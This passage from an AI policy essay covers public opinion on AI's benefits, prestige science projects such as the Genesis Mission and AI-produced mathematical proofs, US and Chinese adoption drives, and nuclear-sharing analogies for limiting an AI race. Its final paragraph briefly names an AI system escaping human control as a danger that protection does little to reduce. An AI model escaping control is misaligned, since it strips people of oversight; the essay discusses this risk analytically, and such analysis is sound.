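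Scientific progress is still the best argument enthusiasts have. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters quotations without naming the speakers. Altman's quotation about scientific progress won 38 percent agreement and 18 percent disagreement. A call to cut red tape by David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, got 35 and 21 percent, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation got 32 and 31. Pope Leo's plea for developers to use moral discernment won 60 percent agreement. Toscano and Stone's institute opposes limits on state AI laws, but it used the speakers' own words. Altman also proposed no policy in his quotation, so a voter could agree with it and still want strict rules.

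### What experiments show

Experiments, unlike polls, can show whether hearing about a benefit changes people's minds, and the effect seems to depend on how much they read. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested one-sentence messages about AI. Support for developing it was 58 percent among people who read no message, 59 percent among those who read about benefits and 55 percent among those who read about dangers. In May 2024, another team ran an experiment with 3,165 people in the United States, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks. The researchers concluded that such framing strongly influences support for AI's development.

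There is causal evidence that the way people hear about AI can affect their support for it. It is unclear how long this effect lasts, since voters outside an experiment may hear about both cures and job losses in the same week.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, came close to a more useful test. Across three experiments with 10,800 people, one group saw only headlines about AI's benefits, and the second experiment also measured support for AI policies. But Hoes and Gilardi were studying whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, so their article doesn't report how the benefit headlines affected policy support. Someone could check this using the public data.

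Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety first than one that put innovation first, although in China the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Everyone had first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, so people can know about the benefits and still prefer safety. The study does not show how much the benefits influenced their choices.

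None of these experiments separates support for wider use of existing models from support for developing stronger ones, the distinction that matters most here. A direct test would tell some participants about a town that secured its waterworks with a model already on sale, then ask separately about support for using such models in more towns and for building more powerful ones. If support rose only for wider use, critics would have little reason to fear publicity about such benefits. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, includes support for AI regulation among its outcomes but is mostly about jobs, incomes and redistribution.

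### Opposition in 2026

Political advertising funded by the AI industry suggests what its donors think persuades voters. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns paid for by groups that the industry funds. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The donors would presumably have mentioned cures if they had thought that cures win votes. The groups have since changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

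Opponents of faster development seem to have an easier case to make. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which a case for safety rules appealed to conservatives and liberals alike. The case began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and mentioned catastrophe only later. Focus groups are small, though, and can't show how many votes such a message would change.

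Many people also object to the data centres that AI needs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. But people can oppose a data centre because of its effects on their neighbourhood without wanting AI to develop more slowly.

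Visible benefits haven't prevented any of this, but opposition might have been stronger without them, so its growth doesn't prove that they have no effect.

Public opinion may also matter less than it seems. Toscano and Stone note that Republican leaders twice failed to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress, and that Trump then signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy. A benefit that impresses a few officials could therefore affect the race without changing public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Although these people aren't politicians, they resemble politicians more than the average voter does.

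### Whether users demand safety

Wider use could instead create voters who want AI to be safe because they depend on it. In Anthropic's survey, the 6 percent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were much less inclined to slow or stop its development. But 74 percent of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71 percent of the public. If adoption makes other people think like these users, support for a pause will fall while support for regulation stays about the same.

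Visible benefits may not win political support for faster development, because people who already like new technology tend to start using it first. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more of them were using AI. This suggests that the link between enthusiasm and use comes more from enthusiasts taking up AI than from users warming to it, unless bad news about AI cancelled out the effect of using it.

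Customers can put pressure on developers too. A hospital can refuse to buy a model that invents test results, and a water company can insist on knowing who sees its records. This pressure will make products safer, but it won't necessarily make developers more cautious in training the next model.

Voters could ask for both AI's benefits and rules on AI, and getting the rules might make them more willing to let the industry build. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, reports that support for banning a data centre fell by 19 points when voters could have the same data centre with mandatory safeguards. A politician who wants AI to go faster might therefore win more support by promising safeguards than by promising cures. The effect on the race would depend on whether the safeguards limit how developers train new models or only how data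 centres affect people living nearby.

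## Prestige science projects and competition among frontier developers

A famous scientific result can impress rival companies, investors and possible recruits as well as voters. It may intensify the capability race, because each developer wants to show that its own models can do as much. Science projects may also divert effort from the race, since researchers and chips assigned to protein research, for example, aren't being used to build the next frontier model.

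### AlphaFold and its Nobel Prize

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, their colleague Kohli (2026) describes using AI on "root node" problems, whose solutions make it easier to solve many others.

DeepMind gained the attention of governments. In November 2024, a month after the Nobel announcement, it and the Royal Society hosted a forum in London where leading scientists said that discoveries made with AI could lead people to trust the technology, according to Axios' *AI's scientific path to trust* (2024). A DeepMind essay published that month, *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), cited the prize and pointed out that no country yet had a comprehensive strategy for AI in science.

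AlphaFold did much less for DeepMind's position in the race. By 2026 the company was trying to catch up in coding, and some of AlphaFold's main authors had left for Anthropic. AlphaFold also didn't start a lasting competition over protein models. Meta released a similar model, ESMFold, in 2022, but the Financial Times reported a year later that Meta had disbanded the team to concentrate on commercial AI. If other developers had felt they had to match AlphaFold, they might have put more of their staff into biology and fewer into language models.

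### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and mentions earlier steps "to win that race", meaning the race for dominance in AI.

The department committed more than $320 million in December and offered another $293 million in March, according to GovConWire. In July the government announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, along with the first 278 projects. A shared platform will give researchers access to federal data, supercomputers and AI tools.

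The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, including childhood cancer, the power grid and the design of nuclear weapon components. Another challenge, developing far more efficient chips, partly for AI computing, would help frontier developers directly, while research on childhood cancer would do little for them. Critics and supporters of Genesis therefore need to judge each challenge separately.

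So far, AI companies have given Genesis more than they have visibly received. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* that 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credit in October. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD accounted for $1.5 billion of that. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. If OpenAI's share is all credit at list price, and serving its models costs 15 to 60 cents per dollar of sales, as it has at Anthropic, the gift will cost OpenAI between $30 million and $120 million. That is well under 1 percent of its costs in 2025, so it diverts very little from frontier research.

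In return, developers get potential customers, as they do when they give waterworks free credit, and perhaps data. According to *White House Orders AI for Science*, the mission would share American data and resources with top AI companies. Large teams applying for the $293 million had to include a private partner, and Wilkinson found that more companies took part in the first awards than universities or national laboratories.

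Genesis is unlikely to bring frontier developers much money. They will receive only a fraction of its $5 billion, and the whole sum is about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even if developers received the full $5 billion every year and bought computing power with it as usual, an 18-month takeoff would end about eight days earlier in Gan's model.

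Genesis may also compete with other science for money. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, some of Genesis's benefit comes at the expense of research that might have done as much good without AI.

Other governments had similar plans before Trump signed the order. China's State Council gave science a prominent place in its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, the European Commission adopted a strategy for AI in science in October, and Britain published one on 20 November, four days before Genesis. None of these plans can have been a response to Genesis, and Genesis followed Britain's too soon to have been a response to it. Developers also gained from the British effort. In December DeepMind agreed to give British scientists early access to some of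 its tools and to open an automated laboratory in Britain, which brought it users and goodwill. Japan responded to Genesis by joining it through a $1 billion partnership in June 2026.

### A year of mathematical results

The developers produced the mathematical results of 2026 without any public programme to encourage them. The results followed an embarrassment in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had only found existing solutions. Hassabis was among those who criticised the claim, according to Live in the Future.

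Seven months later OpenAI had a real result, which outside mathematicians checked before the announcement. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n increases. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

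OpenAI (2026) described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, and said that the ability to keep a long argument coherent would also help to automate research, "most importantly AI research itself". This generality is the main difference from AlphaFold, which showed competitors that AI could predict the shapes of proteins. The Erdős proof showed them that OpenAI was at least level with them, and perhaps ahead, in the general ability they all want. They could have learned much of this from ordinary benchmarks, but benchmark scores get less news coverage.

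On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the company had fully solved 63 percent of them, and 42 percent came with a complete computer-checked proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026). Four days later OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier described that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Developers train models mostly by multiplying matrices, but a method that is faster for enormous matrices can be slower at the sizes they use.

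These projects took almost nothing away from frontier research, which is a reason to doubt that mathematics will keep frontier developers busy. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October release used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so even at $1,000 each the total would be $4 million, plus whatever it spent on a few exceptional results. Anthropic was spending $4 million on computing roughly every hour.

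Many of the intended beneficiaries were unhappy. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026) quotes them as calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians can study and interpret AI's results, just as they do with difficult human work. Both could be right, but a company that wants publicity has more reason to announce new proofs than to pay people to explain them.

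### When one developer answered another

The best evidence that developers respond to one another's prestige projects involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. This question was one of seven problems for which a foundation offers $1 million each.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on related equations for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Neither man's employer officially backed the collaboration, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the million-dollar problems, and on 1 September it set a new internal model to work on the others. About 10,000 agents exchanged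 2.7 million messages and reached a proof in 88 hours. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September.

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports Sam Altman saying that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and that "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI put the cost of its attempt in the millions of dollars. The starting date helps OpenAI in its dispute with Buckmaster, who first contacted the company on 3 September and later accused it of following his approach, which it denies. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent the motive, so Altman's account is good evidence that a rumour about a competitor led the company to act within days.

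This episode is weaker evidence that showpieces speed up the race itself. OpenAI already had the model and used it on a famous problem for four days. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model sooner, or released any model earlier, because of Anthropic. During that time, the computing power the agents used was unavailable for AI research.

The effect on investors could matter more. If the proof led them to fund 1 percent more research compute across the industry, it would speed up the race about as much as the $1 billion programme. Nobody has measured how investors reacted to any of these proofs, and that reaction would be hard to separate from their response to the companies' revenue.

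Other apparent responses show only that one release followed another. OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof came four days after the Riemann proof, but Maier notes that OpenAI had published the faster method in October, so it must have begun that work earlier. Developers have also published studies of scientists in close succession. Google published one in September, Anthropic published *How scientists use Claude* (2026) on 5 November, and OpenAI's Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) followed with *Science at the Frontier*, dated a day later. Liao and colleagues analysed more than half a million messages, which must have taken longer than a day. The companies clearly want the same customers and may have watched one another's publication dates, but the dates alone don't show that one study led to another.

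### What scientists are short of

Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what scientists gain from AI. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and examined 15 million interactions with Gemini. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Google employees led the work, and the survey may include too many frequent AI users because it recruited people through online panels, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

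Scientists spend some of the time they save checking AI's answers. Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it on checking, which would leave them with at most about five of the seven hours. More importantly, 44 percent of all the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 percent and shrunk for about 25 percent.

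More ideas may not produce more discoveries if a laboratory can't test them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory can test five ideas a month and one tested idea in ten turns out to be right. It would average one discovery every two months, even if it had more ideas to test.

| Change | New ideas a month | Tests a month | Share that are right | Discoveries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
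| None | 10 | 5 | 10% | 6 |
| AI doubles the number of ideas | 20 | 5 | 10% | 6 |
| AI also picks better ideas to test | 20 | 5 | 20% | 12 |
| The laboratory doubles its tests instead | 10 | 10 | 10% | 12 |

The third row is the best argument for stronger models. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit how fast research moves, AI can compare past results with new hypotheses and improve the design of the next experiment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) similarly treats choosing what to test as the remaining problem once reasoning is plentiful. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) reports that Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help with this choice. But about half of the scientists in the survey said AI was encouraging them towards safer projects, so a model that picks ideas more likely to work may also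 pick less important ones.

In the example, a second set of laboratory equipment achieves as much as the better model without giving frontier developers anything they can use in the race. Which costs less will vary between fields. Still, much of what scientists do with AI doesn't seem to need a stronger model. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages in OpenAI's study, and Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists combine general models with specialised ones that make predictions in a single field. DeepMind's own researchers seem to agree about the shortage, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

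Mathematics and computer science are exceptions, because a computer can often check the answer. A stronger model can produce finished results in these fields without waiting for laboratory experiments. Much of AI research also produces results that a computer can check. So the fields where scientists would gain most from a better frontier model are also the closest to AI development.

In other fields, robotic laboratories could speed up testing, and Genesis includes a plan for labs that scientists could run from anywhere in the country. But they won't remove the bottleneck soon. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate today are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

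## Government adoption and rivalry between states

Science programmes such as Genesis are a small part of what governments now do to spread AI. The United States and China each have a national plan to get people using it. American officials justify theirs largely as a way to beat rivals, while Chinese officials mostly give economic reasons.

### The American drive

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says slow adoption is holding AI back, especially in large organisations and in health care. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture in industry. It would also give frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit.

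Under the plan, civilian agencies would use AI to serve the public better, the armed forces would use it to keep their "global military preeminence", and owners of critical infrastructure, many of whom have little money, would use it to defend themselves against hackers. The plan also promises lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and the most powerful AI systems in the world, so anyone who praises it for its cyber defence also helps build support for the rest of it.

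In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a nominal $1.

The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini for the Pentagon's workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

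The administration also wants other countries to buy American chips, models and software as a package, and on the day the *AI Action Plan* came out, Trump signed an order to promote such exports. The plan warns that countries that can't buy from America will turn to its rivals. According to the White House's page on the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

Chinese models have gained ground abroad since early 2025 because they are cheap and improving, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By October 2026, China's commerce ministry was objecting to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports.

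### China's "AI Plus" and its export controls

In August 2025, China's State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which called for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and promises to use public funding and procurement. Like the American plan, it goes beyond adoption, with support for AI chips, very large computing clusters and better models.

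On 1 December 2026 Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported official figures putting AI's penetration of key industries above 80 percent. China's 2027 target concerns agents and devices, so this figure doesn't mean that China has met it early. A factory might count as an AI user for using one camera that spots faulty parts. China has also opened more than 30 national bases where companies can try out applications, and its priorities for 2026 to 2030 include mining and emergency response.

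Some of this adoption is much closer to frontier research. A Chinese plan from September 2026 aims to get better coding tools and development platforms to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028 (*China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge*, 2026). Those coding tools could also help the people who build AI, whereas making a mine safer does little for the capability race.

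On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, along with 17 in biomedicine and solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The banned items include the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data. A model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

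- Its computation reaches 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would therefore be exempt from the controls despite their size, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 would not. The ministry took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters have to register certain transfers.

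Chinese officials call the revision routine and say it isn't directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. They also say they want to prevent misuse, which is believable for one banned item, AI that writes and alters malicious code. But the restricted list includes AI that helps find software flaws, and defenders also need such tools.

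Rong traces the controls partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for at least $2 billion, and the Chinese government blocked the sale four months later. Manus became a matter of national security even though it was known for an application rather than a frontier model of its own.

### How adoption can feed rivalry

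Military and government contracts have so far added little to developers' revenue. A generous estimate of the Pentagon's spending in one year is $1.52 billion, which assumes that it spends all $800 million of its four contracts and buys a $20-a-month subscription for each of its 3 million workers. That is about 1.4 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate in August 2026. Even if research compute rose by the same percentage, an 18-month takeoff in Gan's model would end only 2.4 days sooner. The estimate would be too low if the military began to run large numbers of agents, which use far more computing power than a $20 subscription pays for.

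Government orders could matter more in China. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so the same $1.52 billion would raise their AI revenue by about 14 percent. They would have trouble spending it on research, though, because American export controls limit which chips they can buy.

A government can do more for developers with its other powers, such as permitting, than with its budget. Suppose faster permits brought every new data centre into service a month early. If computing power doubles every six months, developers would have about 12 percent more of it at any given time, and the takeoff would end 19 days sooner. That is eight times the effect of the Pentagon's money, and it would cost taxpayers almost nothing. It would work only if developers were waiting for buildings or electricity, because the new data centres would stand partly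 empty if chips were in short supply.

Adoption may make officials more willing to use such powers. A general whose staff rely on a model every day has a reason to want its developer to get electricity and stay ahead of foreign competitors. The American plan also proposes agreements that would give the military priority access to computing in a national emergency. The Intercept, a news site, sued to obtain records of the military's dealings with all four companies. The records show a close relationship, according to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

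A government that uses frontier AI doesn't necessarily depend on a single company. In September 2026, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It still needs some frontier developer, though, and the developers know that a competitor can replace them.

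Fear of falling behind could feed the race more than any contract. The American plan calls for military and intelligence officials to regularly compare AI adoption in the United States with that of its adversaries, and to adjust their own programmes accordingly. If each side did this, an army that adopted new logistics software would give its rival a reason to buy more.

The clearest sign of such a reaction involves Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first gave to selected defenders. AsiaOne reports that Beijing worried about how the model could be used in cyberattacks, and that its capabilities prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. So a model that protected American software also gave Chinese developers a reason to go faster. It's hard to say how much the defensive programme itself contributed, because that depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Keeping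 the model secret might have avoided the reaction, but selling it to everyone would have alarmed Beijing at least as much.

### Could states compete over diffusion instead?

Only one country can be first to build a more powerful AI system, but any number of countries can use existing systems well. American hospitals, for example, lose nothing if Chinese hospitals use AI well. If governments judged their success by how widely people use AI, they might care less about who has the best model.

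Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives governments a selfish reason to promote the use of AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic leadership has depended less on inventing general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, than on spreading them through the economy. This takes decades and a great many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to each industry, and a few brilliant laboratories can't replace them.

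Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools across its factories and became the leading economy. A century later the United States stayed ahead of Japan, even though Japan was so strong in consumer electronics and memory chips that many people expected it to take the lead. Ding's explanation is that American companies used computers much more widely.

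An older school, including George Modelski and William Thompson in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), argues instead that countries become powerful by dominating the most important new industries and taking most of the profits while their lead lasts. Three industrial revolutions are too few to settle which explanation is right, particularly as the winners also had other advantages. For example, the United States had a much larger home market than Germany.

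People who expect superintelligence soon object that a lead could become decisive before the technology has time to spread. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could bring overwhelming military superiority. Ding's history can't rule this out, because neither electricity nor the computer could improve itself. It is better evidence about the AI that hospitals and factories use now than about a system that can do the work of a whole laboratory.

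States could also use Ding's theory to try to win, so it is a poor basis for hoping that they will stop competing. A government that accepted the theory might train more engineers, which would threaten nobody, but it might also try to stop its rival from adopting AI, for example by cutting off its supply of chips. Under their national plans, both governments pursue diffusion and the frontier together, so neither has had to choose.

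### What happened when countries shared nuclear technology

Civil nuclear power is the best-studied case of countries sharing a useful technology that can also help build something dangerous. Researchers disagree about whether this sharing spread nuclear weapons.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann, a political scientist, argues that civil help trains scientists and supplies equipment, so a bomb looks cheaper and more achievable when a crisis comes. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

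Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) compares countries with and without nuclear energy programmes between 1954 and 2000, rather than counting agreements. Those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that the programmes made a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also had political effects that worked against building one. A country with a civil programme attracts more attention from foreign intelligence services, so others are more likely to discover a secret weapons project. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may need foreign fuel and parts.

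The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An agreement can cover training or a research reactor in a country that never builds a power station, so Fuhrmann and Miller were often studying different countries. Foreign help can also make weapons programmes more likely even if they remain rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 countries without foreign help starts a weapons programme, compared with 3 in 100 countries with it. Help would then triple the risk, but 97 of every 100 countries that received it would never start a programme.

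Neither study was an experiment. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought civil nuclear help for that reason, which would make sharing look more dangerous than it was. Fuhrmann controlled statistically for threats and other differences, but nobody can observe what a government secretly intended when it signed an agreement.

The conditions attached to nuclear help seem to matter a great deal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) note in *The IAEA Solution* that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They add that, in Fuhrmann's own study, joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After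 India's nuclear test, most major suppliers began to help only countries that had joined such agreements, which persuaded some countries to join.

### Benefits in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* is a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. In it, Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to ask whether a similar bargain could stop an AI race.

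In the model, a leading state and a lagging one decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research can produce a useful discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery also turns out to be transformative AI, which gives whichever state finds it a permanent advantage at the other's expense. Under the bargain, the laggard stops research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing.

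One of their numerical examples shows why the laggard needs an offer to stop its research. A discovery that both states possess is worth 0.45 per period to each of them, forever. Each period counts for 5 percent less than the one before, so catching up by one discovery is worth about 8.6 to the laggard. Research has a 40 percent chance of producing that discovery, which makes the expected gain about 3.4. The research costs 1, and the expected harm to the laggard from accidents it might cause is 0.25. Because the expected gain exceeds the total of 1.25, the laggard keeps going even with no realistic chance of reaching transformative AI first.

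Whether the two can agree depends on the size of the gap. In this example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it could still win. If it is two behind, both sides prefer the bargain. At three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Lower stakes can also make agreement harder. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from 4 per period to 1, the two can't agree at any gap, because the leader no longer fears the race enough to share in order to avoid it.

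In the model, a leader could also offer money, but this sometimes fails where sharing knowledge would work. Once the laggard has fallen too far behind to catch up, the leader no longer has a reason to pay. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In other cases, only money works.

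*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a later GovAI report by Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of things countries could share, which are the resources for building AI (such as chips and data), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. It also gives several reasons to share, including growth in poorer countries, more control for those countries over the technology they depend on, and the sharer's foreign policy aims.

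The options look quite different once the aim is restraint. The judgements in this table follow from how each option works, and aren't GovAI's.

| What the leader shares | Can it stop later? | Could the recipient still race? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes, if it spends the money on research |
| Access to a model over the internet | Yes | Hardly, unless it has its own developers |
| Chips | It can stop sending more | Yes |
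| Downloadable models or research methods | It can't take them back | Yes |

Miller's work on nuclear energy supports giving other countries access to AI models through the internet. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model has a lot to lose if it breaks an agreement. But Stafford and Trager's model suggests that a close rival would refuse to depend on the leader, because it would then lose the power to make the leader keep its promises. Access might therefore be enough to persuade a small country that was never likely to build a frontier model to join an agreement, but China would probably want more.

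In their national plans, neither the United States nor China currently asks recipients of its AI exports or assistance to give up training powerful models in return. Under its export plan, the United States asks buyers to meet security standards and tries to keep adversaries from benefiting. China's State Council calls AI an "international public good", and a July 2026 plan promises to help developing countries build their skills, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026).

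In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) proposes giving rivals more access to frontier models on secure hardware, with help in using them. Werner argues that if China fears permanent inferiority, it has reason to speed up its AI development, steal American models or even attack Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Access could reduce that fear. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap since 2024, so access alone is probably worth less to Beijing now.

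### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A country with nuclear power stations still has to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and inspectors can measure both. AI has no equally clear boundary between peaceful and dangerous work. The same model can repair a hospital's software and help design the next model, with no physical change for an inspector to notice. Inspectors could count advanced chips, but they would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

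Nuclear suppliers kept some control after a sale because reactors need fuel and spare parts. A developer that releases a model for download has no such control. This matters for exports because these models are among the most attractive things China offers other countries, and the American plan encourages open models too.

The treaty also dealt with a weapon that already existed, and mainly had to stop more countries from getting it. Much of the danger from transformative AI comes from whoever builds it first. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard stops competing, but the leader still goes on to build transformative AI, with less pressure to hurry. They acknowledge that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies. The leader in their model is also a single actor, but a deal between the United States and China would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google racing one another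 unless the American government restrained them as well.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. AsiaOne's account of the talks doesn't mention any exchange of benefits for restraint. The channel could still help verify such a bargain if each side came to trust the other's reports.

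## Whether better protection lowers the stakes or invites more risk

Agreements between rival governments may come late or not at all. Supporters of selective acceleration can reply that protection makes a race less dangerous even if nobody slows down. They can argue that resilience (society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm done with or by AI) limits the damage no matter who wins.

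A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the race brings a 10 percent chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that better protection would save 8,000 of them. Expected deaths would fall from 1,000 to 200. If protection also made developers more reckless, that recklessness would have to raise the chance of an attack to 50 percent to cancel the benefit. The argument is weaker for dangers that protection does little to reduce, such as an AI system escaping human control. A small increase in the chance of such a danger could outweigh the lives protection saves elsewhere.

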